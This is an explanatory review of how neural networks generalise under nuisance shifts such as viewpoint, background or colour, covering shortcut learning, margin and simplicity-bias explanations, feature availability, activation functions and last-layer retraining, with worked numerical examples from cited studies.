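# Generalisation under nuisance shifts in neural networks, and how it depends on learned representations

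## Nuisance variables, nuisance shifts and learned representations

*When and How CNNs Generalize to Out-of-Distribution Category-Viewpoint Combinations* (Madan, Henry and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a neural network that learns to name car models from photographs showing Ford Thunderbirds only from the front and Mitsubishi Lancers only from the side. Such a network may name new frontal photographs of Thunderbirds almost without error and still fail on a Thunderbird seen from the side, even though only the viewpoint has changed and the correct answer is the same.

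A nuisance variable is a factor that changes a network's input but not the correct output, such as viewpoint, lighting or background in object recognition. A nuisance shift is a change between training and test in the distribution of such a factor, or in its joint distribution with the label. Networks that do well on familiar data often lose accuracy under such a shift. *A comparison between humans and AI at recognizing objects in unusual poses* (2024) covers five vision networks and 51 objects. Four of the networks named all 51 objects when they were upright and the fifth missed one, but people with unlimited viewing time clearly beat the networks when the objects were in unusual poses. Saxena, Suglia and Minervini (2026), in *VLM-RobustBench*, found that newer models also have this problem. They gave distorted pictures to nine open-weight models that answer questions about images. On one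 of their two question sets, flipping the picture top to bottom reduced accuracy more than 39 of 42 other distortions did at full strength. Some of that loss may be legitimate, because a flip changes the correct answer to questions about which object is above another, so it is not a nuisance for those questions.

### What makes a variable a nuisance

Achille and Soatto (2017), in *Emergence of Invariance and Disentanglement in Deep Representations*, call a variable n a nuisance for the task of predicting the correct label y from an input x if n affects x but is independent of y. Independence means that I(y; n) = 0, where I is mutual information, the amount by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. For example, when the task is to identify a car's model, viewpoint is a nuisance because it changes the photograph but gives no information about the model. Achille and Soatto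 also prove that, for a label with discrete values, there is always some n independent of y such that x = f(y, n) for a fixed function f, so the label and nuisance together determine the whole image. In this wide sense, the nuisance includes nearly all the information in a photograph, since the label accounts for only a few bits.

Independence is a property of a distribution, though, so two factors can be independent in the world but dependent in a training set. Car model and viewpoint are independent on the street, where anyone can walk round a car, but perfectly dependent in the training set above. Selection often causes such dependence. *Visual Representation Learning Does Not Generalize Strongly Within the Same Domain* (Schott, von Kügelgen and colleagues, 2021) starts from factors such as size and colour that vary freely. Which images enter the training set depends on those factors,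 and that alone is enough to correlate them. *A Fine-Grained Analysis on Distribution Shift* (Wiles, Gowal and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a mammogram, where the label is cancer or benign and the hospital is a nuisance variable. If most of the cancer cases in a training set come from one specialist hospital, the hospital an image comes from predicts its label within that set.

Sometimes the dependence exists in the world as well, since cows do stand on grass more often than penguins do. *Nuisances via Negativa* (Puli, Joshi and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines a nuisance as a feature whose relation to the label varies from one setting to another. This definition allows grass to be a nuisance for recognising cows, whereas requiring strict independence would rule it out. The opposite of a nuisance is a core feature, such as the shape of an animal's head, which relates to the label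 in the same way everywhere. Under either definition, a sensible test for a nuisance is to imagine changing the factor by hand. A cow moved from grass to a beach is still a cow, so grass is a nuisance.

The test requires a specified task, because the same factor can be a nuisance for one task and the target of another. For example, viewpoint is a nuisance when the task is to name a car, but it is the target when the task is to estimate the car's pose. In *OOD-CV* (2021), a benchmark of natural images, 3D pose is one of the nuisances that shift, and pose estimation is one of the three tasks. In *PoseBench*, Yeasmin, Wyatt and Lian (2026) look for an object's rotation in the features of pretrained vision models. They treat the object's position in the frame as the nuisance and reduce its variation by cropping each image around the object. Wiles and colleagues make the same point with shape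 and colour. If the two are correlated in training and a network relies on colour, it will do well after the shift when the task is to name the colour and badly when the task is to name the shape.

### Three kinds of shift

Following Wiles and colleagues, one can factor the distribution of the data as

p(x, y, n) = p(y, n) · p(x | y, n).

A nuisance shift changes only p(y, n), which is how often each label occurs with each nuisance value. The factor p(x | y, n) stays fixed, so images of red squares, for example, are produced by the same process in training and test. The grid below shows an invented example in which the task is to name the shape, and colour is the nuisance. Each cell gives the number of training images for one combination of shape and colour, and the test set has 100 images of every combination.

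| | red | yellow | blue | green |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| square | trained (900), tested | trained (50), tested | trained (50), tested | tested only |
| ellipse | trained (100), tested | trained (900), tested | tested only | tested only |
| heart | trained (50), tested | trained (50), tested | trained (900), tested | tested only |

Colour and shape are correlated in the training images but not in the test images, which is a correlation shift. The eight trained cells are enough to produce it. A rule that uses colour alone (red means square, yellow means ellipse, blue means heart) is right on 2,700 of the 3,000 training images. Its in-distribution accuracy, on new images in the same proportions, would also be about 90 percent. Its out-of-distribution (OOD) accuracy, on test images in the nine cells with familiar colours, is one in three. A rule that uses shape is always right on both kinds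 of new image.

Green never occurs in training, so the green column is a case of unseen values. Schott and colleagues distinguish interpolation, where a network trained on small and large hearts is tested on medium ones, from extrapolation, where a network trained on small and medium hearts is tested on large ones. Wiles and colleagues treat unseen values as the extreme case of what they call low-data drift, where a value is rare in training. They also require the training set to contain at least two values of the nuisance. If it had only one colour, it would contain no evidence that changing the colour leaves the label unchanged.

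The blue ellipse is an unseen combination, because training includes blue shapes and ellipses but no blue ellipses. The Thunderbird seen from the side is another. Unseen combinations are close to correlation shift, since a combination that never appears in training is the limiting case of one that appears rarely. *OoD-Bench* (2021) instead divides shifts into two kinds. A correlation shift changes the frequencies of values that occur both before and after the shift, while a "diversity shift" involves values that occur only before or only after it.

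Even large datasets do not contain every combination of factor values. Uselis, Dittadi and Oh (2025), in *Does Data Scaling Lead to Visual Compositional Generalization?*, tabulated nouns against adjectives in LAION-400M, a very large collection of captioned web images, and found that most cells were empty. Plausible pairs such as "tiny seat" and "melted apple" were rare or missing. Collecting more images fills these gaps slowly, because the number of combinations grows exponentially with the number of factors. Ten factors with ten values each make ten billion combinations. In their experiments, Uselis and colleagues use a square grid with n values of each factor, train on k cells in every row and column, and test on the rest. With n = 4 and k = 2, they train on eight cells and test on the other eight.

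Outside the laboratory, different kinds of shift occur together. In *An Analysis of Model Robustness across Concurrent Distribution Shifts*, Jeon, Choi and colleagues (2025) compared more than 100,000 models and found that several simultaneous shifts usually reduce performance more than a single shift does. However, when one shift in a combination was especially hard, the easier ones reduced performance little further.

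### What a network computes on the way to its answer

An image classifier passes its input through a series of layers. A layer's representation of an input is the vector of activations it computes for that input. When no layer is named, "representation" usually refers to the activations of the layer just before the output. For a photograph of a car, this might be a list of 512 numbers. The last layer turns this list, h, into class probabilities by computing softmax(Wh + b). Each class gets a score, which is a weighted sum of the activations plus a constant, and softmax converts the scores into positive numbers that add up to one. The last layer is therefore only a linear classifier. If the representation of a Thunderbird seen from the side falls on the Lancer side of the boundary between the two classes, the network classifies the car as a Lancer.

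One can therefore study what a representation contains separately from how the last layer uses it. *Understanding intermediate layers using linear classifier probes* (Alain and Bengio, 2016) introduced the linear probe for this purpose. A probe is a new linear classifier trained on the activations of one layer while the network stays frozen. On ResNet-50, a standard image network, probes for the object class had an error of 99 percent at the input and 31 percent at the last block. No layer can add information about the image, so later layers only make the class easier to predict with a linear classifier. A probe can also be trained to predict a nuisance variable. If a probe can recover viewpoint from a car classifier's representation, the representation still contains information about viewpoint, though the last layer may not use it.

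A representation is invariant to a nuisance when it stays the same as the nuisance changes: one vector for the Thunderbird, front or side. It is equivariant when it changes in a fixed, predictable way. Lenc and Vedaldi (2014), in *Understanding image representations by measuring their equivariance and equivalence*, already treated invariance as a special case of equivariance, and the definition in Schlesinger, Gatterbauer and Walters (2026), in *Measuring Learned Equivariance*, makes it plain why. For a transformation g of the input, such as a quarter turn, a function f is equivariant if

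f(g·x) = ρ(g) f(x),

where ρ(g) is a transformation of the output that depends on g but not on x. Invariance is the case in which ρ(g) does nothing. Schott and colleagues illustrate the two with an object that moves across an image: the bounding box that a detector draws round it should move by the same amount (equivariance), and the name of the object should not change (invariance). The output need not transform the way the input does. Schlesinger and colleagues test an edge filter whose output, after a half turn of the image, comes back turned and with its sign reversed, which is a perfectly good equivariance.

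Achille and Soatto define a representation z as invariant to a nuisance n when the mutual information I(z; n) is zero. Whether this holds depends on the data distribution. In the biased car set, the car model determines the viewpoint, so any representation that identifies the car model also reveals the viewpoint and fails the criterion. The criterion only makes sense under a distribution in which label and nuisance are independent.

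A neuron that never fires is invariant to everything, so a useful neuron also needs selectivity, a stronger response to one class or value than to the rest. Madan and colleagues compute selectivity as (â − ā)/(â + ā), where â is the neuron's average activation for its preferred class and ā is its average for the other classes. A neuron that averages 0.8 on Thunderbirds and 0.2 on other cars scores 0.6. However, it could reach that average by responding strongly to frontal views and barely at all to side views, in which case its selectivity would not help to recognise a Thunderbird from the side.

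### Why the training data cannot settle the matter

In *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks*, Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues (2020) trained a small network with three fully connected layers to tell stars from moons. The stars were always at the top right or bottom left of the image, and the moons were in the other two corners. At least three rules solve this problem: classify by shape, by number of white pixels (moons are smaller), or by location. All three give the same answers on the training images and on new images of the same kind, so training error and in-distribution accuracy can't distinguish them. When the objects appear in other corners, the location rule fails but the shape rule still works. The network had learned the location rule, which is a case of shortcut learning from a correlated nuisance.

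More data of the same kind would not have helped, and Puli and colleagues prove a general version of this. For any learning algorithm, there is a family of distributions, differing only in how the nuisance relates to the label, where the algorithm trained on data from one member does no better than chance on another, even though a single rule is 90 percent accurate on every member.

A toy case shows how this can happen. Let the input be two numbers, a and b, each +1 or −1. In training, each matches the label 90 percent of the time, independently of the other given the label. In one world a is the core feature and b the nuisance, and in a second world the roles are swapped, but the training data are identical in both. An algorithm that predicts the label from a gets 90 percent in the first world, whatever b does. In the second world it gets zero if a shifts to always being the opposite of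 the label. An algorithm that uses b has the same problem with the worlds swapped. A compromise that follows a and b where they agree and guesses at random where they differ gets 45 percent in either world once the nuisance is always the opposite of the label.

So the learner's inductive bias, rather than fit to the data, determines which of the rules it learns. *AI Biases as Asymmetries* (2025) quotes Tom Mitchell's 1980 definition of inductive bias as "any basis for choosing one generalization over another" apart from consistency with the training instances. Architecture is one such basis. Geirhos and colleagues point out that a convolutional network, which applies the same filters at every position, could not have taken the location shortcut (at least if it then pools over positions). An inductive bias need not single out one function. *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility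 in Modern Machine Learning* (2020) documents training pipelines, in fields from medical imaging to genomics, that can return many predictors that perform equally well on held-out data but behave very differently in deployment.

### Why the experiments use digits, toys and synthetic vectors

To find out which rule a network has learned, an experimenter has to vary the label and the nuisance independently. Ordinary photographs rarely allow this because their viewpoints, backgrounds and lighting vary together, in proportions that nobody chose. *CNS-Bench* (Dünkel, Jesslen and colleagues, 2025) compares the alternatives. Synthetic corruptions such as added noise are easy to control but miss much of what changes in the real world. Rendering gives precise control, but it requires a 3D model for every class and reproduces weather such as snow poorly. Text-to-image generators cover many classes,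 but some of their pictures no longer show the intended object, and Dünkel and colleagues had to build a filter to remove those.

In a small artificial dataset, the experimenter can set p(y, n) for each combination of y and n. Madan and colleagues place handwritten digits from 0 to 8 in one of nine positions, which gives 81 combinations. They vary how many of these combinations appear in training but keep the total number of training images constant, so that the effect of variety is not confused with the effect of quantity. Other experimenters colour or rotate the digits. The dSprites dataset contains simple flat shapes in every combination of shape, scale, orientation and position. With rendered cars or toys on a turntable, experimenters can control viewpoint in the same way. Others replace images with synthetic vectors, like a and b above, and if the model is simple enough, the outcome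 of training can then be derived mathematically.

These datasets lack realism, which can make a large difference to performance. Schott and colleagues trained more than 2,000 models to predict factors such as size and colour, and the models did significantly worse on held-out values and combinations of these factors when the datasets were more realistic. A mechanism that explains failures on coloured digits may explain only part of what goes wrong on photographs.

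## Why training favours a nuisance that predicts the label

If the core feature is noisy, a correlated nuisance carries extra information about the label, and the most accurate predictor on the training distribution uses both. But in the images of stars and moons that Geirhos and colleagues used, shape alone predicted the label of every training image, and the network still learned location. In Waterbirds, a standard dataset of birds pasted onto land or water backgrounds, the bird's body determines the label, so the background adds no information. Yet networks trained on these images do much worse on birds against the unusual background. Either feature would fit most or all of such a training set, so the networks' reliance on the nuisance must come from how training weights the two features.

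### The smallest weights that fit the data

In a simple example, a linear classifier has two inputs, a core feature and a nuisance. The label y is +1 or −1, the core feature is y, and the nuisance is 3y, so the nuisance carries the same information but is three times as large. The classifier's score is w₁ times the core feature plus w₂ times the nuisance, and its prediction is the sign of the score. The margin of an example is y times its score, so it is positive when the prediction is right and grows with confidence.

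With two classes, the usual training loss (cross-entropy) is log(1 + e^(−margin)). It approaches zero as the margin grows without reaching it, so gradient descent keeps enlarging the weights, and only their direction settles. Soudry and colleagues proved in 2018 that, when a linear classifier can separate the classes, the weights settle in the direction of the max-margin classifier, which is the smallest weight vector with a margin of at least 1 on every example.

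In the example, every training margin equals w₁ + 3w₂. The weights (1, 0) use only the core feature and give a margin of 1 with a squared length of 1. The shortest weight vector with a margin of 1 is (0.1, 0.3), since 0.1 + 0.9 = 1, and its squared length is 0.1. Nine tenths of its score comes from the nuisance, even though the core feature is just as reliable in training. This happens because a unit of weight adds more to the score when it multiplies a larger input. If the nuisance flips at test time, the score of a positive example falls from 1 to 0.1 − 0.9 = −0.8, and the classifier is wrong on every example.

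One exception in the training set would prevent this. If one example has the nuisance −3y, its margin is w₁ − 3w₂. This margin and that of the ordinary examples must both be at least 1, and adding the two conditions gives w₁ ≥ 1, so the smallest solution is (1, 0). The number of ordinary examples does not affect this result.

In *Understanding the failure modes of out-of-distribution generalization*, Nagarajan, Andreassen and Neyshabur (2020) begin by reducing the recognition of cows and camels to four points, one for each combination of animal and background. They note that the max-margin classifier ignores the background, however strongly it correlates with the animal. Real training sets nearly always contain some cows on sand, so if the four points captured everything that matters, those few cows would be enough for a classifier to learn to ignore the background.

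### Exceptions that are cheap to memorise

The exception forced the two-input classifier to use the core feature alone because it had no other way to fit that example. With more inputs, it can fit the exception using noise. Suppose each example also has 300 random numbers of typical size 1, unrelated to the label. The weights (0.1, 0.3) give the exception a margin of −0.8, so it needs another 1.8 to reach a margin of 1. The classifier can supply this with small weights on the noise, proportional to the exception's own random numbers. These add only 1.8²/300, or about 0.011, to the squared length of the weights. They also shift the margins of the ordinary examples by about 0.1 each, so all the weights have to grow somewhat to restore the margin of 1. The total squared length is still well below the 1 needed to use the core feature alone. The classifier is now right on every training example,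 but it still misclassifies a new example with a flipped nuisance, with a margin near −0.8.

Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) ran an experiment of this kind in *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*. Their nuisance was ten times the size of the core feature and matched the label in 90 percent of 1,000 training examples, but in only 10 percent of test examples. Each example had 300 inputs, most of them noise. A linear model trained with cross-entropy fitted every training example, yet its test accuracy was below 40 percent even after 50,000 passes through the data. It was right on about 90 percent of the test examples where the nuisance matched the label and on about 30 percent of the rest. The model had fewer weights than training examples, so an excess of parameters can't be the cause of its low test accuracy.

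They also prove that the max-margin classifier gets more of its score from the nuisance than from the core feature when exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data, there are enough noise inputs for the number of exceptions, and the nuisance is large enough. The key step is showing that noise weights built from the exceptions raise the margins of those exceptions in proportion to the number of inputs, d, but disturb the other examples only in proportion to √d. The theorem does not specify its constants, so it is unclear whether it covers the experiment, which had roughly 100 exceptions and 300 inputs. Slow convergence, discussed below, may explain part of the experiment's result.

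The same thing can happen with real images that contain no pure noise. Nagarajan and colleagues split the MNIST handwritten digits into two classes, 0 to 4 and 5 to 9, and passed each image through a random transformation with so many outputs that a linear classifier could separate the classes. They then fitted max-margin classifiers to these core features alone and found that the weights had to be larger when there were more training images. They do not prove this, but suspect the reason is that a larger sample includes rarer and harder images.

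This growth makes exceptions cheap. Let ‖w_all‖ be the length of the smallest weights that fit the whole training set with core features, and ‖w_min‖ the length needed for the exceptions alone. A classifier can use the core features for everything, at a cost of ‖w_all‖. Or it can use the nuisance for the majority and spend only a little more than ‖w_min‖ on the core features, to deal with the exceptions. Nagarajan and colleagues call the gap between the two lengths a geometric skew. For a nuisance that takes the values +1 and −1, they prove that its weight w_sp in the max-margin classifier satisfies, roughly,

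1 − 2√(‖w_min‖ / ‖w_all‖) ≤ w_sp ≤ ‖w_all‖ / ‖w_min‖ − 1.

If the exceptions need a hundredth of the full length, the nuisance weight is at least 0.8, so flipping the nuisance reduces the margin by at least 1.6. A margin of 1 would fall to −0.6 or lower. If the exceptions need nine tenths of the full length, the nuisance weight is at most about 0.11, and a flip reduces the margin by at most about 0.22.

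The digits behaved accordingly. Nagarajan and colleagues added one number to each image as a stand-in for background colour and varied how strongly it correlated with the class in training. As the correlation rose from none to complete, the max-margin classifier's accuracy on test images with the relation reversed fell steadily. They also drew a line on the small photographs of CIFAR-10, with a colour that correlated with the class during training only, and a ResNet lost at least 10 percent accuracy when the correlation disappeared. (Networks can also lose accuracy when the nuisance has no correlation with the label at all.)

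Nagarajan and colleagues excluded easier explanations for why a classifier would use the nuisance. In their theory, the core features determine the label, have the same distribution before and after the shift, occupy separate inputs from the nuisance, and are independent of it within each class. If the core features and the nuisance were dependent within each class, for example always summing to 1 in one class and −1 in the other, a max-margin classifier would use both for that reason alone.

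### Early steps that take very long to undo

A model can still learn to rely on the nuisance when the training set has no geometric skew, because training stops after a finite number of steps. In the two-input example, if a share p of the training examples have the nuisance 3y and the rest have −3y, the max-margin classifier is (1, 0). But the first step of gradient descent from zero weights is proportional to the average of y times the input, which is 1 for the core feature and 3(2p − 1) for the nuisance. With p = 0.9, the nuisance weight therefore grows 2.4 times as fast as the core weight at first.

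What happens next is easiest to calculate with the loss e^(−margin), which behaves much like cross-entropy once margins are large. The ordinary examples push the nuisance weight up with a force proportional to p·e^(−w₁−3w₂), and the exceptions push it down with a force proportional to (1 − p)·e^(−w₁+3w₂). The two are equal when

w₂ = ln(p / (1 − p)) / 6,

which is about 0.37 for p = 0.9. The nuisance weight then stays there. Its relative influence shrinks only because the core weight keeps growing, and the core weight grows like the logarithm of training time, since the gradients fade as the examples become well fitted. To halve the nuisance's contribution relative to that of the core feature, one has to square the training time, from a thousand steps to a million, say.

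Nagarajan and colleagues call this a statistical skew and prove that it holds more generally. In any dataset that meets their conditions and has no geometric skew, the ratio between the two contributions decays as 1/ln t, times a factor that is zero when p is one half and increases with p. When they trained a linear model on 2,048 examples of the four-point task, the nuisance's share of the weights seemed to stall at a higher level when the correlation was stronger.

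One experiment used duplicate images to separate the effect of frequency from the geometric effect in neural networks. It started with two copies of a set of images, one with the nuisance aligned with the label and one with it opposed, so a network trained on both had no reason to use the nuisance. The aligned copy was then repeated until it outnumbered the other ten to one. Repeating images adds no new points to fit, so the geometry stays the same. Networks trained on the repeated set were still more vulnerable to changes in the nuisance, both for a fully connected network on the digits and for a ResNet on CIFAR-10. Frequency alone is therefore enough to produce some reliance on the nuisance, even when the distinct examples pair every image equally often with each value of the nuisance.

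### Simple features crowd out complex ones

So far, both features have been linear, and the nuisance had the advantage of size or frequency. Many nuisances also have the advantage that a network can use them with a simpler rule. For example, average colour is enough to separate grass from sand, whereas separating a cow's shape from a camel's takes a more complex calculation. Simplicity bias is the tendency of trained networks to fit their data with simple functions, and researchers have often used it to explain why large networks generalise well. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020), in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, examined its effect when a simple and a complex feature both predict the label.

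They measure a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces that the best decision boundary on that feature needs. Their simple feature lies between 0.1 and 1 for one class and between −1 and −0.1 for the other, so one cut at zero separates the classes. Their complex feature, a 5-slab, falls into one of five separate intervals that alternate between the classes, so separating them takes four cuts. Each input has one simple feature and 49 complex ones, and each of the 50 predicts the label perfectly on its own.

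After training, Shah and colleagues replaced a feature's values with values from other examples, which breaks its link to the label, and measured how well the network still ranked positive examples above negative ones. The score is 1.0 for a perfect ranking and 0.5 for chance. Randomising the one simple feature reduced it to 0.50. Randomising all 49 complex features left it at 1.00, as did randomising 249 of them in a larger version. The networks relied entirely on the simple feature and had become invariant to every other source of information about the label. They were able to learn the complex features, since they reached 100 percent accuracy when trained without the simple one.

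The result also holds for images. Shah and colleagues placed a digit above each photograph, always pairing a zero with a car and a one with a truck. Four standard image networks trained on these pairs used only the digit, and swapping the photographs had essentially no effect on their outputs. One of the four reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

Networks can rely on a simple feature even when it predicts the label less accurately than a complex one. In another dataset, the simple feature could predict at most 95 percent of labels, while each complex feature (now with seven intervals) could predict all of them. With every optimiser setting Shah and colleagues tried, the networks still relied on the simple feature alone and had a test accuracy of about 95 percent. Their training accuracy was between 98 and almost 100 percent, so they must have fitted many of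 the ambiguous training examples in a way that did not carry over to new ones, much as the linear classifier did with its exceptions.

Shah and colleagues prove a version of this for a network with one hidden layer of ReLUs, units that pass on a positive input unchanged and output zero for a negative one. The data have one linear feature, one feature with three intervals, and noise. After a constant number of training steps, the weights on the linear feature are about √d times as large as those on the three-interval feature, where d is the number of inputs, and the weights on the three-interval feature have hardly moved from their starting values. The proof covers only these early steps, but the experiments suggest that networks trained to the end have the same bias.

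### Predictivity against availability

Counting cuts is a narrow measure of how easy a feature is to use. In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) use the broader term availability for how easily a network can extract a feature from the input. They contrast it with predictivity, how often the feature indicates the right label, and build datasets in which they can set the two separately.

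Each example starts from two numbers, a core feature and a nuisance, drawn from overlapping bell curves whose centres depend on the class. The distance between a feature's centres determines its predictivity, or how well it predicts the class. Hermann and colleagues kept predictivity at 90 percent for the core feature and varied it for the nuisance. They then multiplied each number by an availability factor and spread it along its own random direction in a 100-dimensional input. Because neither feature predicts the class perfectly, even the statistically optimal classifier relies somewhat on the nuisance. They therefore measured bias as the trained network's reliance on the nuisance minus that of the optimal classifier, on a scale from −1 to 1.

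When both features were 90 percent predictive of the label, networks favoured the more available one. When the nuisance was available enough, they favoured it even though it was less predictive. In one setting, the nuisance was 85 percent predictive and 64 times as large as the core feature, and the bias towards it increased with network depth. Networks also favoured the nuisance when Hermann and colleagues gave both features the same amplitude but passed the core feature through more layers of a random nonlinear transformation. This preference fits well with simplicity bias.

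In images, a feature can be more available because it covers more area. Hermann and colleagues drew a circle and a square, and the colour of each predicted the class. A ResNet-18 relied too much on the larger object, even when that object was a less predictive nuisance four times the size of the other. For Waterbirds, they kept the bird 99 percent predictive and made the background less available by enlarging the bird, deleting patches of background or removing its colour. Each change improved accuracy on birds against the wrong background. The correlation in the training set stayed the same, so it can't account for these differences.

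Linear models showed little of this bias, but a single hidden layer of ReLU or tanh units (tanh is a smooth S-shaped function) was enough to produce it. The linear classifier in the margin example did favour the larger feature, because many weight vectors fit the data perfectly and the length of the weights determined which one training found. Hermann and colleagues instead used overlapping classes and squared error, for which one linear function fits best. Making a feature 64 times larger then only makes its best weight 64 times smaller, and the predictions stay the same. Scale therefore affects a fully trained linear model only when several weight vectors fit the data equally well.

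Hermann and colleagues also give a theoretical argument for the role of nonlinearity. A very wide network behaves approximately like kernel regression, a method that predicts from a fixed measure of similarity between inputs, the kernel. On their data, the kernel of a linear network can express only one pattern, a weighted sum of the two features. The kernel of a ReLU network, which they replace with a quadratic approximation, can express that sum and also a curved pattern that depends on the length and angle of the input. They then make one feature slightly more available and calculate how much the shape of the learned function changes. With a single pattern, the shape cannot change at all. With two patterns, the mixture shifts, and the difference in sensitivity between the features has the sign of

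a₁²μ₁² − a₂²μ₂²,

where a is a feature's availability and μ, which increases with predictivity, is the distance of its class centres from zero. If two features are equally predictive, the bias is always towards the more available one. For a nuisance at 85 percent and a core feature at 90 percent, μ is about 1.04 and 1.28, so the balance tips once the nuisance is about 1.24 times as available.

The argument gives the direction of the bias but not its size, because the difference first appears in the ninth derivative. The theorem shows that nonlinearity adds a source of bias, but not that linear models have none. Its linear function weights each feature by its availability, so with availabilities of 1 and 3 and equal predictivity, it has the same direction as (0.1, 0.3). This function counts as unbiased only because its shape does not respond to further small changes.

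### Margins or simplicity

Puli and colleagues offer the margin as an alternative to simplicity bias, and the two explanations make different predictions. When the nuisance and the core feature are both linear, each needs one cut, so simplicity bias favours neither. The margin explanation predicts that the network will rely on the larger one, as Puli and colleagues found. They also object that simplicity describes which feature a network learns early but doesn't explain why it fails to learn a more predictive feature later. The bias towards large margins concerns the solution that training eventually reaches.

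The data of Shah and colleagues are harder to reconcile with the margin explanation. A classifier that averaged all the features would keep the examples about √d times as far from its decision boundary as one that used only the simple feature. Networks that maximised this distance would therefore use the complex features too, but trained networks rely on the simple one. Shah and colleagues also prove that this happens even when the gap between the classes is much smaller on the simple feature than on the complex one. These results don't quite refute the margin explanation, because the theory behind it concerns the size of the weights, not distance in the input. The two are equivalent in a linear classifier, but they can differ in a nonlinear network, where a rule with four cuts may need large weights even when its boundary is far from the data.

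The explanations also suggest different remedies. If large margins are the problem, a different loss should help even with the same architecture. Puli and colleagues therefore used losses that fall until the margin reaches a threshold and then rise, which pushes all examples towards the same margin. The simplest adds a penalty on the squared score to the ordinary loss, and Pezeshki and colleagues had already proposed it in 2021 for different reasons. In the two-input example, equal margins mean that w₁ + 3w₂ = w₁ − 3w₂, so w₂ must be zero. Puli and colleagues prove that this carries over to their task with noise, as long as there are more examples than inputs.

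They tested four such losses on Waterbirds, on celebrity photographs in which gender correlates with blond hair, and on online comments in which mentions of demographic groups correlate with toxicity. They measured accuracy on the combination of label and nuisance where the model was least accurate.

| | Ordinary cross-entropy | Four margin-controlling losses |
|---|---|---|
| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
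| Celebrity photographs | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
| Online comments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

These are averages over only two runs, and the result for ordinary training on the celebrity photographs varied by more than nine points. But the margin-controlling losses also did better on all three datasets when Puli and colleagues tuned every method without any labels for the nuisance. In that setting they also beat two methods that need more computation, both of which first train an ordinary model to guess which examples are exceptions. (Other remedies retrain only the last layer or penalise features whose relation to the label varies.) Changing the learning rate and weight decay, which pulls the weights towards zero, shifted the worst-group accuracy of ordinary training on the celebrity photographs by more than 20 points. The best run had similar losses on exceptions and ordinary examples, which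 Puli and colleagues take as a sign that such settings keep margins from growing.

These gains are good evidence that the margin matters in real networks, but the remedy works only if the nuisance fails to match the label in some training examples. When it matches every label, the weights (0.1, 0.3) already give each example a margin of exactly 1, so a loss that encourages equal margins has nothing to correct. This is the case for the stacked digits and photographs, where simplicity seems the better explanation. The margin explanation fits best when the nuisance is large, linear and an imperfect predictor of the label. Most real datasets probably involve some of both.

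### How much of the bias comes from the activation function

A preference for simple functions may be part of the cause, and much of that preference is present before training, although it is usually attributed to gradient descent. In *Neural Redshift*, Teney, Hartmann and colleagues (2024) evaluated untrained networks with random weights on a grid of inputs. They measured the complexity of each resulting function, for example by its share of high frequencies. Nearly all the ReLU networks computed simple functions, whatever their depth and the size of their weights. With tanh, sine or Gaussian activations (the function each unit applies to its summed input), complexity rose sharply with depth and weight size. Residual connections, which add a layer's input to its output, and layer normalisation, which rescales the activations, also favoured simple functions, while the width of the network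 made no difference.

A network's complexity at the start of training also affects which feature it learns. Teney, Hartmann and colleagues placed a band of colour beside handwritten digits and trained networks to predict a number that both the digit and the colour indicated. They multiplied the input to each activation function by a constant, which makes tanh, sine and Gaussian networks more complex at the start when it is larger. Networks with a small constant relied on colour. Those with an intermediate constant learned the digit best, and accuracy on the digit fell again with larger constants. Adding complexity is therefore not a general cure, since it helped only up to the level that suited the digits.

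Teney, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, learned the activation function itself. They defined it by its values at about 50 points joined by straight lines, so it could take almost any shape. They repeatedly trained a small network from new random weights with the current function, then adjusted the function to reduce the loss on separate validation data. Afterwards they fixed the function and trained new networks with it in the ordinary way.

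Teney, Jiang and colleagues tested this on collages of a digit and a CIFAR-10 photograph. There were ten classes, and both tiles predicted the label in training. A ReLU network relied entirely on the digit, so its accuracy was at chance (10 percent) when only the photograph predicted the label. The researchers then learned one activation function using validation images in which only the photograph predicted the label, and another using images in which only the digit did. Each function made the trained network rely more on the corresponding tile, although the training images, loss and optimiser were the same. In the appendix to *Do We Always Need the Simplicity Bias?*, the effect was somewhat clearer when they also limited the size of the weights, and less distinct when they replaced the CIFAR-10 images with photographs of house numbers.

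The shift was only partial, as accuracy on the photographs remained below that of a network trained on collages where only the photograph was informative. With enough further training, the network went back to relying mainly on the digit. The activation function can temporarily change which feature a network uses, but something in the training process still favours the simple one. The method also needs validation images in which the nuisance is uninformative, so users must already know what the nuisance is. For ordinary image classification, the search produced functions close to the ReLU and its smooth variants, with little or no gain in accuracy. The preference for simple functions that suits those tasks also leads networks to rely on the digit in collages that contain one.

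## Whether the fault lies in the features or in the last layer

When Shah and colleagues paired digits with photographs, their networks ignored the photographs completely. The networks may never have computed anything useful about the photographs, or they may have computed it and given it no weight in the last layer. In *Mitigating Spurious Correlations with Memorization-Guided Dataset De-Biasing* (2026), the part of the output that depends on the nuisance converges much faster than the rest, but a network could still learn the core feature later.

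The two-input classifier from the margin example shows how to tell the two cases apart. Suppose its inputs are the activations of a network's last hidden layer, with size 1 for the core feature and 3 for the nuisance, and the last layer has weights (0.1, 0.3). If we freeze the hidden layer and refit the last layer on data where the nuisance opposes the label as often as it matches it, the smallest weights with a margin of 1 are (1, 0). The new classifier is correct whatever the value of the nuisance, so the fault was in the last layer. If the hidden layer had computed only the nuisance, no last layer could beat chance on the balanced data, and the fault would be in the features.

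### Refitting the last layer

Kirichenko, Izmailov and Wilson (2022), in *Last Layer Re-Training is Sufficient for Robustness to Spurious Correlations*, applied this test to several datasets, including Waterbirds, where only 240 of the 4,795 training images show a bird on the unusual background. An ordinarily trained network was 73.8 percent accurate on its worst combination of label and nuisance (its worst-group accuracy). With the backgrounds replaced by plain grey, the same network reached 93.7 percent. Even a network trained without any images of birds on the unusual background went from 38.4 to 94 percent. Both networks could recognise the birds, but the backgrounds overrode that information.

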